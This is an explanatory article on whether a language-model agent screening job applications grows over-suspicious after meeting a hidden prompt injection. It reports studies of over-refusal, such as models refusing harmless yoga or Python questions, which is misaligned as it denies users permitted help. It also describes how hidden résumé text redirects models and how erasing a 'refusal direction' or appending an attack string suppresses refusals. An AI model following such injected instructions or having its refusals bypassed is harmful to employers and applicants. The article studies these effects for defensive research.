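# Does a language model stay on alert after an attack? How hostile content changes later answers in the same session

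## What it would mean for a model to stay alarmed

Companies use large language models, programs that produce text in response to text, to answer questions and, increasingly, to work through queues of e-mails, contracts, support tickets or job applications. Some of this input is hostile. A user may ask for something the model should not provide, or a stranger may plant instructions in a document in the hope that the model will follow them. Most safety research examines whether the model resists at that moment. Much less research examines how it handles the next item, or the thirtieth item after that. The model may treat harmless material with more suspicion than before, become less careful, or show no effect of the attack in its later answers. "Staying alarmed" means the first outcome, and it describes only the model's behavior.

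Suppose a company has an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, assess 50 job applications. The agent assesses them one after another in a single session, a continuous run in which earlier material stays available to it. The ninth application contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to rate this applicant first. The agent does not follow it and marks the application as manipulated. Applications 10 to 50 come from other people and contain no such instructions, though some have odd formatting or a boastful summary at the top. Does the agent assess them as it would have if the ninth application had been ordinary?

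### How a résumé can give orders

The trick in the ninth application is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the model reads to redirect it from its user's task. Security researchers call the injection indirect when it arrives in outside material, such as a web page or a résumé, rather than in the user's own message. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes how a simple screening program extracts all the text from the file, including text that no human reader would notice, and pastes it straight after the employer's instructions. The injection works because the model then receives one stream of words in which nothing marks where the employer's text stops and the applicant's starts. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications.

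Real applicants hide text in their résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruiting-software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. The applicants had matched the text to the background colour, shrunk it to one point or less in size, or placed it off the page. After checking flagged résumés by hand, the researchers estimated that 86% were genuine cases, but they regard 1% as a lower bound because the detector also misses some. At that rate, a random batch of 50 résumés has roughly a 40% chance of containing at least one with hidden text.

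Most of these résumés are less hostile than the ninth application, though. More than 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills or invented experience, with no instruction to the model. In extracted text, these passages look like any other résumé content, so a model that reads only that text has little to react to. Based on the proportions Zhang and colleagues report, about one résumé in 1,400 contains an explicit hidden instruction, or about one in every 28 batches of 50 résumés.

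Research on screening has mostly measured what happens to the applicant who cheats. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten résumés in one prompt. When one of ten equally qualified candidates added an instruction to be ranked above the rest, that résumé rose about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and a little over two with GPT-4o-mini. The paper lists spillover onto the other candidates among the things it did not model. Spillover would also be hard to detect in a ranking, since one résumé cannot rise unless others fall. The agent in the example therefore assesses each application separately, so that a change in later assessments cannot result simply from another résumé moving up.

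### What carries over from one application to the next

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the agent has the same weights at application 50 as at application 1, and any attacks it read in between have not trained it.

The text the model reads does change. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a "working memory" distinct from the model's training data. While the agent assesses application 10, the window holds the employer's instructions, the nine earlier applications and the agent's own remarks on each. The model keeps no running record of its own. Each call is independent, as the newsletter *Context Windows Aren't Memory* explains,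 and the session feels continuous to a user because the surrounding software supplies the accumulated text every time.

Given the same weights, settings and text, a model assigns the same probability to each possible answer, whatever happened beforehand. So if the agent treats application 10 differently after an attack, either something in its context window differs or other software has affected the outcome.

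### Refusal, measured one request at a time

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. For the screening agent, the corresponding mistake is a false positive, in which it flags a clean application as manipulated or will not process it.

Researchers have measured over-refusal for some years, mostly with single requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe one-sentence questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, for instance by declining and then answering anyway. The set soon became too easy for newer models. Cui and colleagues replaced it with 80,000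 prompts, made by having one model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones and others filter the results. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones.

Each prompt in these tests stands alone, so the scores measure how readily a model refuses at the start of a conversation but not how an earlier attack affects it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring that effect by using scenarios of 20 prompts each, in which the model also received up to four of its previous replies. Refusals rose as the scenarios went on. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and with 56% over all twenty. But the prompts changed from turn to turn, so some of the decline may come from harder questions. The study also had no pairs of scenarios that differed only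 in whether they contained an attack.

### Where a lasting effect could sit

The obvious candidate is the text itself. After application 9, the context window contains the hidden instruction and the agent's own reply, in which it reported that it had found and flagged manipulation. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and a refused precedent, an earlier reply that declined a request, is one such pattern. On this account, the agent flags application 10 partly because it has a recent example of flagging to imitate.

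A second possibility is that the model's internal representations encode something general, such as "this material is hostile", that affects how the model handles everything after it. These representations are long lists of numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, for every word or piece of a word, and it derives its next word from them. If they did encode hostility in this way, the agent would become warier even if its reply to application 9 were missing from the window, and it could also be warier of items that look nothing like a doctored résumé.

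The remaining candidate is the software around the model. Providers run separate programs that inspect requests and replies and can issue a provider block, which is a refusal the model did not write. Some of these programs judge the whole conversation rather than a single request, and once they have marked a session as risky, they may restrict everything that follows. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) found that harmless image requests in ChatGPT kept failing until the user opened a new chat, and this kind of restriction is one possible explanation.

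Deleting text separates some of these explanations. Suppose the operator removes application 9 and the agent's reply to it before application 10 arrives. An effect that came from the text should vanish. So should one that came from the model's internal representations, because the model computes those from the text and they don't exist without it. A restriction that the provider's software has attached to the session would remain. Deletion can therefore test whether the software is responsible, but it can't distinguish the text from the representations. To do that, a researcher has to alter the representations directly while keeping the words the same, which requires access to the model's internals, or remove only the agent's reply and see whether the hidden instruction is enough to produce the effect.

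The timing of the deletion matters too. By application 30, the agent has written twenty more assessments, and if the attack made it suspicious, some of them will contain suspicious remarks. Those remarks remain after application 9 is deleted and can keep the agent suspicious.

Commercial products remove old text in different ways. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest material first, so application 9 would fall out of the context window at a predictable point. For long sessions, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary can still preserve the warning if it includes the fact that one applicant tried to manipulate the process.

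Opening a new session is the more thorough remedy. It clears the context window and ends any restriction that applies only to the old session, but not one that the provider has attached to the user's account. Material from earlier sessions can still carry over. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes from previous sessions before the user types anything. A screening agent with a similar feature might begin Tuesday's batch with a note about Monday's white text.

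### Measuring carryover

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe carryover effects, in which one occurrence of a behaviour makes another more likely later in the conversation. They estimate these effects by counting how often a refusal follows a refusal and an answer follows an answer. However, their main conversations place similar questions next to each other, and similar questions would tend to draw similar responses even from a model that could not see the earlier turns. Isolating the effect of an attack requires two sets of sessions that differ only in whether the attack is present.

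Call the attack the trigger. Exposed sessions contain it, and control sessions have the same later items in the same order without it. The carryover at distance *k* is then

*C*(*k*) = *r*<sub>exposed</sub>(*k*) − *r*<sub>control</sub>(*k*)

where *r*(*k*) is the share of sessions in which the model refuses or flags the *k*-th item after the trigger. Application 10 is at distance 1 and application 50 at distance 41. If the agent flagged application 12 in 14 of 100 exposed sessions and in 4 of 100 control sessions (invented figures), the carryover at distance 3 would be 10 percentage points. Subtracting the control rate removes whatever is peculiar to application 12, and also any drift that comes merely from a long session.

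For the screening agent, the right control is a session with an ordinary ninth application, because leaving that slot empty would mix the effect of an attack with the effect of one more item. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) put the same requests for a critical opinion to nine commercial models in several ways. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when the request opened the conversation, 13.8% when it came after an extreme version of the same request, which the model usually refused, and 0.3% when it came after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The extreme request thus made the model more cautious than an empty start did, but less cautious than the harmless question did.

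The smaller the carryover, the more sessions a study needs to detect it. If an agent wrongly flags 2% of clean applications normally and 4% after an attack, its error rate has doubled, but a study would need about 1,100 sessions of each type to detect that reliably at a single distance from the attack. With a few dozen sessions, a study can detect only very large effects.

*Duration* depends on whether *C*(*k*) shrinks as *k* grows. An effect might fade over five applications, hold steady to the end, or stop abruptly when the hostile text leaves the context window. The order of the applications has to vary between pairs of sessions, because a borderline résumé that is always at distance 2 will make the effect look short-lived.

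*Spread* is the range of later items that the effect reaches. It could be limited to applications with strange formatting, extend to every application, or affect a different job altogether, such as drafting an interview invitation. Clean and hostile items should be counted separately, because getting better at catching a second hidden instruction is an improvement. Whether extra suspicion of everyone else is reasonable depends on how far one attack predicts another. If fifty strangers applied independently, an attack in one application is almost no evidence about the others, but it might be informative if all fifty came from the same recruitment agency. Even so, if 1% of applications are normally hostile, a tenfold rise in the odds would leave about nine in ten later applications clean.

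The *sign* of *C*(*k*) can be positive, meaning more refusals or flags after the trigger, or negative, meaning fewer, and both occur. In Jordan's experiment, refusing an extreme request on an unrelated topic made two of Anthropic's Opus models more willing to answer the next question than when that question came first, by 16.8 and 10.7 percentage points, and made five other models significantly less willing. Those figures use an empty start as the baseline and come from a single family of questions, so they are weak evidence about résumés. Because the effect can go in either direction, an average over several models could be near zero even when most of them had changed their behaviour.

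## How earlier turns pull later answers towards the same behaviour

If text in the context window makes the screening agent warier after application 9, it must do so through the same process that produces any other answer.

### From an old refusal to a new answer

A model's internal representations consist of one list of numbers for each token, a word or piece of a word, and every layer of the model revises these lists. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step that matters here as

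*x̃*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub> + Attn(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i</sub>)

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the list for the token at position *i*. The second term is attention, a weighted mixture of information from that position and all the positions before it. The model works out new weights for every token. After the last layer it converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

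An old refusal can therefore affect a new answer in two ways. The model can attend to the refusal directly while writing the answer. It can also attend to the refusal earlier, while processing application 10, so that the numbers it computes for the new applicant's words already partly reflect application 9.

Attention lets earlier turns influence later answers, and training makes that influence favour repetition. Models learn to predict text, and in most text a pattern that has occurred several times will probably occur again. Users exploit this with few-shot prompting, in which they put some worked examples before a new question and the model answers in the same style.

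Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents treat their own earlier replies, even poor ones, as examples of this kind. They measured how much attention the tokens of a new reply give to each part of the context. The tenth token, for instance, attended disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position in earlier replies. As a session grew, the share of attention going to earlier replies rose steadily, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about the same. If the screening agent behaves like this, the opening words of a new assessment, where a refusal usually appears, draw on the opening words of old ones.

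Removing old replies helped the agents. Across eight tasks, including mazes and web shopping, the small open model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 68.9 when the software cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached twelve rounds. Replacing the deleted part with a summary gave 68.8, so Wan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of summaries to the deletion.

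A shorter history could help for other reasons, though, and attention to a passage does not prove that the passage determined the answer. The researchers also trained models to prefer the actions those models had chosen when given a short history. This raised Qwen3-8B's score with the full history to 59.0, which suggests that copying was part of the problem. The same training did not help Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were about finding good actions, so the results are only weak evidence about refusals.

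Jordan cites two earlier experiments on refusals. Wei and colleagues (2023) inserted invented examples of refusals into the context, and attacks then succeeded less often. Anil and colleagues (2024) inserted hundreds of examples of a model complying, and compliance with harmful requests rose. Examples in the context can therefore make a model more or less likely to refuse, at least when the next request is itself harmful.

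### A direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to refusal. A list of numbers defines a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, much as two numbers define one on a map. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models. For each layer and each position just after the instruction, they averaged the internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

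Two interventions tested whether this direction affects behaviour. To erase it, they replaced every internal list *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂*<sup>T</sup>*x*)

where *r̂* is the chosen direction, scaled to length one. The subtraction removes whatever part of *x* points along *r̂*. The models then largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

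The yoga request had not changed, so a shift in the model's internal numbers was enough to produce an over-refusal. If an earlier attack left even part of that shift behind, the model might refuse later harmless requests too. But these tests gave the models one request at a time, so they don't show whether an attack leaves such a shift.

Other text in the context can affect whether a model refuses a request. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction. These components normally attended to the harmful instruction. When the researchers appended a meaningless string that attackers use to defeat refusals, the components attended to the string instead, and the refusal signal fell to about the level of a harmless request. This result comes from one model and one string, and the string weakened the refusal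 signal, but text that strengthens it could work the same way.

Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues had already left open whether their direction represented refusal or something like "harm" or "danger".

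Directions may also change during a session. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, mainly when the statement is relevant to the conversation. Pushing the model along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points. So a researcher who finds the refusal direction using single requests can't assume it works the same way at application 30.

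### Refusals in a row

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Simhi and colleagues measured how far refusals persist across whole conversations. They used three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They also studied hallucination, meaning here wrong answers to factual questions, and sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. They used two datasets for each behaviour and ran 100 conversations with each model on each dataset. Each conversation had 20 alternating user and model turns.

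The refusal questions came from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of requests that a safe model should mostly decline. The researchers ordered each collection by following each question with the most similar one not yet used, and each conversation took a consecutive run from that order. They opened every refusal conversation with a planted exchange in which the assistant replies "I refuse to answer that question," so these conversations don't show how a model behaves without an earlier refusal.

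A program then labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "cannot". The list included "don't" and "do not", which can easily occur in a helpful answer. The researchers checked 900 replies by hand across all three behaviours and found that the program had mislabelled 6.5% on average.

They treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The two states are refusing and answering. Counting how often each followed the other gives a transition matrix, shown here for SORRY-Bench, averaged over the three models:

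| | Refuses next | Answers next |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After an answer | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of the matrix is the sum of the two entries for repeating the previous turn's behaviour, here 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous turn carried no information about the next, both rows would be identical and the trace would be 1. The trace was 1.59 for Do-Not-Answer, 1.13 and 1.12 for the two hallucination datasets, and 1.33 and 1.14 for the sycophancy datasets, so refusal was the most persistent of the three behaviours.

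Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the gap between the rows. On SORRY-Bench a model was 57 percentage points more likely to refuse after a refusal than after an answer. In a two-state chain this gap shrinks by the same factor at every step, so after *k* turns it is

gap(*k*) = 0.57<sup>*k*</sup>

which gives about 0.32 after two turns, 0.19 after three and 0.06 after five. If an attack affected the screening agent in this way, applications 10 and 11 would bear most of the effect and application 20 almost none.

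The gap between what follows a refusal and what follows an answer comes mostly from the answers. Over a long conversation, the chain in the table settles at a refusal rate of about 77%. Compared with that rate, a refusal raises the chance of refusing next by 13 percentage points, while an answer lowers it by 44. Most of the persistence on SORRY-Bench is therefore answers following answers, in a collection where the model normally refuses. In a queue of job applications, nearly everything is harmless, and the study has no data on how a refusal affects later answers there.

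Simhi and colleagues also tested whether it is enough to consider only the previous turn. They compared runs of two or three refusals with runs that differed only in starting with an answer. The most recent turn had by far the most influence, but turns two and three steps back still had some, so the real gap probably closes more slowly than the formula predicts.

To link this behaviour to what happens inside the models, the researchers recorded each model's internal numbers at the first token of each response, at a layer 85% of the way through the model. They averaged these numbers separately for refusals and answers, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angles ranged from 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, compared with 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 pairings of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces, with a rank correlation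 of 0.78, where 1 would mean that both measures put all 18 in the same order. The researchers describe a "geometric trap", in which a wide separation between the two states makes it hard for the model to switch between them.

The data do not fully support that description. Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, whereas right and wrong factual answers can begin with almost anything, so a wide angle at the first token may partly reflect wording. The theory predicts that a model switching between refusing and answering will stop short of the full angle, but on SORRY-Bench, where persistence was among the strongest, the models covered 94% of the angle when they switched. The authors present the link as a correlation and do not claim that the geometry causes the persistence.

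### Similar questions or the earlier refusal?

The order of the questions could explain much of the gap more simply. Suppose a model with no memory of earlier turns refuses 90% of questions about weapons and 30% of questions about stereotypes, and half the conversations are about each topic. In the pooled data, the model would refuse 75% of the time after a refusal and 37.5% of the time after an answer, because a refusal makes it more likely that the conversation is about weapons. The gap would be nearly 0.38 without any carryover, and it would not fade with distance while the topic stayed the same. A slowly changing topic could also explain why turns two and three steps back seemed to matter.

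Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant tests. In one, they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring questions had nothing particular in common. In the other, they used only 200 questions, so that the same question came up in many conversations, and compared the model's responses just after it had refused with those just after it had answered. They ran this second test only on Llama and kept only questions that had appeared in both situations. The table gives the gap (the trace minus 1) for each test.

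| Design | Models | SORRY-Bench | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions in sequence | Average of three | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled questions | Average of three | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Same question, different previous response | Llama only | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Shuffling removed most of the effect. The remaining effect was about as large as the reported variation between models, 0.11 on SORRY-Bench and 0.04 on Do-Not-Answer. But the angles between the internal states hardly changed. On SORRY-Bench, Llama's angle was 67 degrees with similar questions and 69 with shuffled ones. A wide angle between the states is therefore not enough to keep a model refusing.

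The drop after shuffling has two possible explanations. Similar questions may draw similar responses, as in the invented example, or the model may copy an earlier refusal more readily when the new question resembles the one it refused. Holding the question fixed helps to separate these explanations, because differences in the responses then can't come from differences between questions. Gaps of 17 and 5 percentage points remain, which suggests that most of the original persistence came from the questions, although the comparison is rough because it sets Llama against an average of three models.

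These two figures come from adding the published rates for repeated refusals and repeated answers. Compared with the main results, the row labels in the published table seem to be swapped on all six datasets. As printed, Llama refused the selected SORRY-Bench questions 44% of the time after a refusal and 27% after an answer. If the labels are swapped back, the rates are 73% and 56%. The gap is 17 percentage points either way, but the overall refusal rate is uncertain.

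Even the smaller gap may not be entirely due to the previous refusal. The conversations started at different points in the ordered list, so their earlier material differed and could have influenced both the previous response and the current one. A cleaner experiment would insert either a refusal or an answer as the previous response and keep everything else the same. If the previous refusal does account for the full 0.17, the same formula gives a gap of about 3 points after two turns and half a point after three.

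Context clearly changed some decisions. Among questions that came up more than once, Llama refused in some conversations and answered in others for about 10% of the SORRY-Bench questions and 16% of the Do-Not-Answer questions. The figures were similar in shuffled conversations, at 8% and 17%. The models always chose their most probable next token, so the differences didn't come from random sampling. The counts don't show what earlier in the conversation changed the decision on these borderline questions.

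The résumé queue is like the first design in that every item is the same kind of document and the agent does the same job each time. Copying earlier behaviour is most likely under these conditions. But the applicants are independent, so the queue should lack the part of the persistence that came from runs of similarly dangerous questions. The smaller gaps are therefore the more relevant guide, although they still come from mostly harmful requests.

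Simhi and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but only for hallucination and sycophancy. They left out refusal because blocks by the providers could have distorted the counts, so the results don't show whether refusals persist in commercial systems. The traces ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, broadly like those of the open models.

Jordan's experiment does cover refusals in commercial models, and a shared topic had a different effect there. All nine models were more willing to give a critical opinion after refusing an extreme version of the same request than after refusing an extreme request on another subject. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 percentage points and was statistically significant for seven models. If similarity always strengthened copying, the related refusal should have made the models less willing than the unrelated one. However, the request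 for a critical opinion was also milder than the related request they had refused. Jordan suggests that a model can grant the milder request without contradicting its earlier refusal, because that refusal objected to something more extreme.

The same experiment is evidence against a simple rule that answering one request makes a model more likely to answer the next. A harmless factual question on the same topic, which the models were meant to answer, lowered compliance with the opinion request on all nine models, by 17.8 points overall. Perhaps a factual answer sets a tone that makes an opinion seem out of place, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also had no harmless opening question on an unrelated topic, so the drop of 11.8 to 30.5 points that five models showed after a refusal on an unrelated topic could come from the refusal or from the change of subject.

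### Shifts without any refusal

A session can change a model's later answers even when it contains no earlier refusal for the model to imitate. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, had them talk or read at length, then asked again and counted how often the position changed.

In the conversations, a model debated moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests with another model that took the opposite side. The researchers chose safety requests that one of the two models had accepted and the other had refused. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model used a specific technique, such as presenting facts, GPT-5's rate reached 72.7%. The models' stated positions changed early, but their choices of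 action kept changing as the conversations grew longer.

Reading had a smaller effect. The researchers gave models political and historical texts of up to 80,000 words to summarise and asked them about 51 political issues before and after. Grok 4 changed its stated position 27.2% of the time, GPT-5 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. When the models searched the web for their own material instead, they changed position 1.7% to 10.8% of the time. They mostly kept short excerpts and summaries of what they found, which may be why they changed position less often.

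Some tests measured actions by giving the model software tools and a job. In one, it approved or denied entry applications at a border checkpoint, including one from an applicant with no documents. Across all such tasks, between 9.1% and 25.6% of decisions changed after the model read the texts, depending on the model. The screening agent's situation is similar, except that the texts expressed political views and most résumés do not. The result suggests that 49 ordinary applications could alter how an agent judges the fiftieth. However, the comparison did not measure how often a model changes its answer when asked twice with nothing in between, so some of the smaller shifts may be ordinary variation.

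Geng and colleagues also tested which part of the text caused the shifts. They replaced the sentences most relevant to each question with a redaction notice, and separately gave the models only those sentences. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of the questions in this test, and it still shifted on 90% after the researchers removed the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information on the topic. But the ten most relevant sentences alone produced a shift on 76.7% of the questions, and the top fifty produced a shift on 90%, so for this model either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was nearly enough to produce the same result.

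If the general drift of a long text can change a model's answers, deleting the obviously relevant lines may leave much of the carryover effect in place. Geng and colleagues questioned the models immediately after the reading or debate, so it is unknown how long such shifts last once a session moves on to other work.

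## Whether the model carries an inner state of alarm

A person can stay tense for an hour after a fright, even though the cause is gone. The screening agent would be alarmed in this sense if application 9 caused a change inside the model that then lasted by itself. Alternatively, the agent may reread application 9, which is still in the context window, each time it assesses someone new, and be affected afresh. Either way it would flag too many later applications, so its behaviour in an ordinary session is not enough to tell which is happening. The distinction concerns how the model computes its answers and leaves open whether it feels anything.

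### What a lasting state would look like

The researchers behind *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) built a lasting state on purpose. They gave an agent an explicit record of its affect, or emotional tone, and a simple rule updated the record each turn. A rule of this type can be written as

*s*<sub>t</sub> = *λs*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*e*<sub>t</sub>

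where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state after item *t*, *e*<sub>t</sub> is how alarming that item is, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. If *λ* is 0.8, about half of an attack's effect on the state remains three items later, even if the operator has deleted every word of the attack. The agent recovered after hostile input and showed hysteresis, meaning that its state depended on what had happened before as well as on the current input. A control version that worked out its affect independently at each turn showed neither.

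An ordinary language model stores no such variable. Like the control version, it recomputes everything at each call, but from the whole session rather than just the latest turn. Its recovery could therefore be delayed even without a lasting state.

"Rereading" is a slightly loose description, though, because the software usually stores the internal numbers the model has computed for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. When the model assesses application 30, it looks up the stored numbers for application 9. The stored numbers for applications 10 to 29 may also partly reflect application 9, so a general signal of hostility could reach application 30 through them without the model returning to the original text.

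This relay is the closest thing to a persisting state such a model can have, and it still depends on the text. It disappears if the operator deletes application 9 and the model reprocesses the rest of the session.

### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

The best-known attempt to measure something like alarm in a language model is *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4 the part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory that measures how anxious a person feels at the moment. It contains 20 statements, such as "I am tense". The model rated each from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80.

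The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the questionnaire. In the second, it read a traumatic first-person story of about 300 words before the questionnaire. The story described a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger or a military experience. In the third, the model read the story and then a mindfulness exercise of similar length before the questionnaire.

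| Text before each statement | Mean score | How psychologists read that score in a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Moderate to high anxiety |

Every story raised the score, with averages ranging from 61.6 for the accident to 77.2 for the military experience. Relaxation had a less even effect, with scores ranging from 31, about the same as with no story, to 70 across the 25 pairings of story and exercise. The 25 published scores average 45.3. The mean printed for one exercise doesn't match its five scores, but the difference hardly matters. A neutral passage about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any of the stories did, and a neutral extract from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any of the exercises did.

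The content of the text mattered, not just the presence of extra words. But the experiment could not show that any effect persisted, because the researchers sent each of the 20 statements in a separate call and pasted the story in again every time. GPT-4 never answered the questionnaire after the story had left its context window or after doing other work in between. When the University of Zurich announced the results, it listed the dynamics of longer conversations among the open questions.

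It is also unclear whether the score measures the model's own state or the narrator's. If a story ends with its narrator hiding from gunfire and the next line is "I am tense", a program that continues text will tend to agree even if it has no such state of its own, because "I" has meant the frightened narrator for the past 300 words. The control passage about legislatures doesn't rule this out, since it has no frightened narrator to imitate. A stronger control would describe the same events happening to someone else, or ask the model to rate the narrator and itself separately.

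The relaxation results fit this explanation too, because the text before the statement now ends calmly. In two of the pairings, the score fell to 31 even though the whole traumatic story was still in the prompt. Distressing text in the context window is therefore not enough to keep the score high, and the text that follows can matter as much. Scores for the military story stayed higher, between 45 and 70 after relaxation.

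Ben-Zion and colleagues use the term "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers. They tested a single model between November 2023 and March 2024, and did not check whether a high score changed how it performed other tasks. They cite Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023), who found that anxiety-inducing prompts made models' answers more biased. Distressing text may therefore affect later decisions even if the questionnaire records only the mood of the text. For the screening agent, changes in decisions are what matter, but a hidden instruction to rank one applicant first is very different from a story about an ambush.

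### Emotion in the internal numbers

Researchers can avoid the problems of questionnaires by examining a model's internal numbers. In the most prominent example, recounted in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, much as other researchers had found a direction for refusal. They used stories about emotions and told the story writer not to name the emotion or use its synonyms, so that the directions would capture the concept and not the word. The directions worked across contexts, and altering them changed the model's outputs. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and make no claim about subjective experience.

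*World Properties without World Models* questions part of this evidence. A story about fear contains many words associated with fear even if it never says "afraid". The paper repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors for a text was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics and when the emotion word was banned. A model could therefore produce these results using only associations between words and emotions. The original stories are not public, so the paper tested the method, not Claude's response to the same material.

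The criticism doesn't undermine two kinds of evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changed while the wording stayed almost the same, and averaged word vectors can't test those. They also can't explain why altering a direction changes what the model writes. If an attack activated a direction like this, the direction could plausibly affect the agent's decisions.

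A direction that appears in many contexts may not stay active between them, since the model may compute it anew for each passage. If a researcher found a fear-like direction active at application 30, the cause could be application 9, the agent's own remarks about manipulation, or an applicant's description of working in an emergency ward.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to classify comments as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions. For Qwen3-8B, the probe was right 81% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. In the small open models they studied, probes could still detect the emotion of the user's message hundreds of tokens into the model's reply.

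A few hundred tokens is roughly the length of one application's assessment, so we can infer little from this about a queue of 50 applications. It also doesn't show that a state persists, because the user's message was still in the context window throughout, and a reply to an angry message may itself contain words about anger. A probe trained to recognise emotion in comments may also be detecting the model's record of how the user sounded, which the model needs to reply sensibly.

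*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence that the latest message matters more than any earlier state. It studies a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default character as a helpful assistant. The researchers used numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 user messages to predict where the model's next reply would fall along this direction. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

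If alarm worked the same way, it would jump at application 9 and drop back at application 10. However, the researchers note that the messages came from running conversations, so the latest one often reflected what came earlier. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret, because when neighbouring messages are alike, the latest one can't explain much of the change between replies, whether or not the model carries anything over. A more direct test would give the model the same message after different histories and compare the positions.

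### Frustration and suspicion over several turns

Some models react more strongly as a session goes on. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and told them after each attempt that the answer was wrong. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. The average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% did.

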